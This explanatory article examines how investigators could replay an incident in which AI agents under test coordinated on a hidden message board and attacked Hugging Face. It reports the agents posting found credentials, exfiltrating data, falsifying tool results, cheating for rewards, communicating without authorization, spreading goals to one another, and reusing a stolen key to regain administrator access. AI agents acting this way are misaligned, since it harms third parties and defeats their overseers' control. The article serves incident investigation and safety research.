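On the morning of July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face account credentials on the internet and posted them on the board. Wijk and colleagues mention two credentials, while OpenAI counts 14 in its technical report. Would the attack have happened without that post?

An investigator first has to define the outcome. One choice is the number of agents that had joined the attack by 01:30 UTC on July 12, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues don't know why they stopped, but suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs. The replays would have to stop at the same point.

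Removing the post from the board would leave the credentials in the context of the agent that wrote it. That agent might notice that the post was missing and write it again. Early on July 11, the same agent also found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers, which set off the mass attack. It could perhaps have done this even if nobody else had seen the credentials. The investigator could delete the credentials from that agent's context too, but that would test the effect of finding them, not of posting them.

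Another agent might also have found credentials. Several were looking because an agent had asked the board for some on July 9. OpenAI reports that agents had found exposed Hugging Face credentials on at least two days in May. The post may therefore be a case of pre-emption, in which removing one cause lets another produce the same effect.

The posts of July 11 are better candidates. After the discovery, a second agent reproduced it and posted its version, and a third issued an alert and set up a place on the board to organize the work. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. Any one of these posts might have been enough to cause the rise, so the investigator would have to remove them both separately and together.

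### What the log contains

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues 1.2 million entries from the main board. Most were pieces of files that agents had split to fit the board's length limit. The company also provided about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, recording each agent's actions and written reasoning.

The researchers checked how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They found the action for 93 messages and traced six more only to an agent in the set. They concluded that the transcripts covered slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. On earlier visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI estimated covered roughly 30 percent. A replay built from that smaller set would have had to keep most of the affected agents' posts as recorded.

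Even the larger set has gaps, which matter more for a replay than for a history of the incident. The agents also used other message boards, and some exchanged files through outside services. If they shared the credentials in either of those ways, removing the post would not remove every copy.

A replay also depends on knowing everything each agent read. For each stretch of transcript that fit into a model's context, Wijk and colleagues had a model pick out the ten most important messages the agent read and the five most important it wrote. That was enough to reconstruct the main projects on the board, but it left out most of the smaller influences. An ordinary program could probably recover many of the missing links by searching the transcripts for the text of each post.

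The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for single actions. The researchers estimated these from points where an agent saw the real time, for example in a reply from a website. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. The tests came disproportionately from parts of the transcripts where known times were close together.

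In the first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or about one every nine seconds, so more than one message appeared in twelve seconds on average. An agent's transcript should still show which posts it received when it opened the board, so the investigator can often work out who read what without exact times, but restoring the whole board and hundreds of agents to the same moment is harder.

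**Resets.** The agents' containers sometimes crashed and restarted from an earlier state. Recent steps then disappeared from the agent's memory and transcript, but its posts stayed on the board. One agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3 to 4 percent of what agents did after finding the board.

An investigator who keeps such posts as recorded may leave stale copies of the removed content on the board. The investigator could instead rerun the agent from its state before the lost steps and reset it at the original moment. That requires knowing when the reset happened, which the researchers could only estimate.

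**False entries.** In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, agents had falsified tool results. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. They would still cause mismatches between a restored run and the log, because the log does not show what the tool actually returned.

### The model and its surroundings

The largest obstacle is access to the research model. In an update of July 28, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted research access to it. Wijk and colleagues could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. OpenAI still has the model in restricted storage, so a replay remains possible if it allows one.

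A replay would need much stronger isolation than the original test had, because it would set hundreds of copies of the model to work on the same tasks that led them to attack another company.

The investigator would also have to rebuild the agents' environment as it was on July 10, including the package service that OpenAI has since removed. The replay would need an imitation of Hugging Face with the same weaknesses as the original, or the attack would fail in the control replays too. The agents had also used accounts on four other services, as well as various public websites. Each would need a stand-in that could answer requests no agent made the first time.

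A replay would also need to restore the agents that never used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which 1,200 used the board, and in a replay some of the others might find it. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts only for agents that found the board, so they lacked the starting states of the rest.

### What one replay might cost

Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in credits over six days, almost entirely to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyze the records. They could check only part of its work. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An investigator who used a model to find the affected agents would have to guard against similar mistakes.

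The following figures are an illustration, not an estimate from either investigation. Suppose that removing the credentials post affects 1,000 agents. Each takes 1,500 more steps before the runs stop, adds 1,000 tokens per step, and rereads an average of 100,000 tokens each time:

```
new text:   1,000 agents × 1,500 steps × 1,000 tokens   = 1.5 billion tokens
rereading:  1,000 agents × 1,500 steps × 100,000 tokens = 150 billion tokens
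```

At an assumed $10 per million new tokens and 50 cents per million reread tokens, one replay would cost $90,000. Four control replays and four removal replays would cost $720,000. That is the fewest that could give a statistically significant result when each replay counts as one observation. Each replay would take about 40 hours at the agents' original pace. OpenAI could easily afford to test one post this way, but testing 50 posts separately would cost about $18 million.

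A smaller experiment may have been feasible in August. Wijk and colleagues could query GPT-5.6 Sol, and they had 122 transcripts from agents that ran on it. They could have taken each of these agents that had read the July 11 posts, restored its context from just before it read them, and generated its next decision 20 times with the posts and 20 times without them. Even if all 122 agents had read the posts and each attempt used 100,000 tokens, this would have taken about 490 million tokens, and by their last visit OpenAI was allowing them 400 million a minute.

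This would have measured the posts' direct effect on an agent's first decision to join, with everything else on the board kept as recorded. It would have provided little evidence about the research model, which ran most of the agents, and none about how the attack would have developed without the posts.

### Evidence of contagion and of common causes

The timing of the surge on July 11 is strong evidence of contagion. Agents had spent most of the previous day trying to get at private data on Hugging Face, with little success. Then one found a way in, others posted about it, and hundreds joined within hours. It is unlikely that they all made the same discovery independently on the same morning. But the timing doesn't show that any one post was necessary. Without it, the attack might still have spread a day later.

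One coordinating agent also had wide influence. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received assignments from it, directly or through other agents. With a sample this small, the true share could be from 17 to 48 percent. An agent that receives an assignment may ignore it, or may already have planned to do the same work.

The agents' written reasons for joining point to both contagion and a common cause. Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, though they did not have time to check the labels closely. Twenty-five cited an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 wanted to help their peers. But 97 wanted information about the grading or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Those aims came from the test, which all the agents shared. One agent gave both kinds of reason: "However task impossible, peers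 doing it. We should continue." The labels overlap, and an agent could easily have got its motive from the task and learned from the board how to act on it.

The difficulty of the tasks was clearly a common cause. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Difficulty helps explain why agents went looking for help, but not why so many of them turned to Hugging Face on the same morning. An investigator could test its effect by keeping the board and giving the agents only tasks that models had solved before.

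OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to use the board. Either explanation fits, because an agent that works longer has more time to get stuck and to come across other agents' posts.

Some inventions arose independently and then spread. On July 9, an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but no one used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. More agents gradually adopted the practice, and the next day an agent looked at a third agent's mailbox and explicitly copied it.

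The agents could not always tell copying from independent discovery. The agent that founded the main board wrote in its reasoning that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously, although its own messages had inspired many of them.

Removing every post would remove those that discouraged parts of the attack as well as those that encouraged it. For example, one agent asked on the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the plan.

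### The board that came back

OpenAI had already accidentally removed every post from an earlier board. Agents had been leaving these posts in the package service since May 12. Their heavy use of the service made it fail on July 4, and OpenAI took it offline the next day. On July 6, OpenAI brought a rebuilt version online, erasing the posts. It resumed the tests on July 7, and by the afternoon of July 8 agents were leaving messages again, using a different method. The agent that started the main board that night did not know that others had started one a few hours earlier.

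This suggests that agents could start a board without reading any of the old posts, provided the rebuild erased them all. But it is a poor test of the old board's influence, because OpenAI had trained the research model while that board existed. Training strengthens behavior that earns rewards, so if messages from other agents helped the model succeed, training could have taught it to look for such messages again. Clearing the board did not undo what the model had learned, which is another stale copy, stored in the model itself.

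OpenAI's later review of one training run gives some support to this explanation. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The company thinks the habit grew out of training in which agents had an official tool for working together. In that case, the model might have built a board in July even if the earlier one had never existed. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat the training from a version of the model that predates May 12, with no way for agents to leave messages.

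The test also changed more than the posts, because OpenAI removed shared credentials and blocked several routes through the service at the same time. It had no control run in which the old posts stayed.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns that contributed to the incident: cheating to earn rewards, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Training could have produced a tendency toward all four before any agent read a post in July. Only the last is contagion by definition, and a removal replay could measure how much it added to the incident.

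Leftover material did matter later in the month. On July 19, in a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found a secret key that earlier agents had stolen and left in the package service, and used it to regain administrator access. The earlier agents certainly influenced them, because an agent can't guess a secret key the way it can think of a message board by itself. This doesn't show whether the later agents would have found another way in without the key.

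### The access METR asked for

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems. On July 28, 2026, the day before it agreed on the terms of this investigation with OpenAI, METR published a post on how independent researchers should investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access it asked for. Most of it would also help with a replay:

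| Access METR asked for | What Wijk and colleagues had | Use in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Running all the models involved and reproducing the behavior in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol only | Re-running the affected agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems | Finding the affected agents and restoring the starting point |
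| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Learning how the logs came about and what is missing from them |
| Searching the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope | Judging what the model had learned before July |

For even deeper investigations, METR suggested ablation tests, in which researchers leave out part of the training data and see how the model's behavior changes. An ablation test applies the logic of a removal replay to training, and it is the test needed in the case of the cleared board. It would probably cost far more than a replay, because researchers would have to train a model again.

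METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI has since announced closer monitoring of its agents' reasoning and tools for stopping tests quickly. In its published plan, it does not mention saving the snapshots of agents and their surroundings that a replay of a future incident would need.
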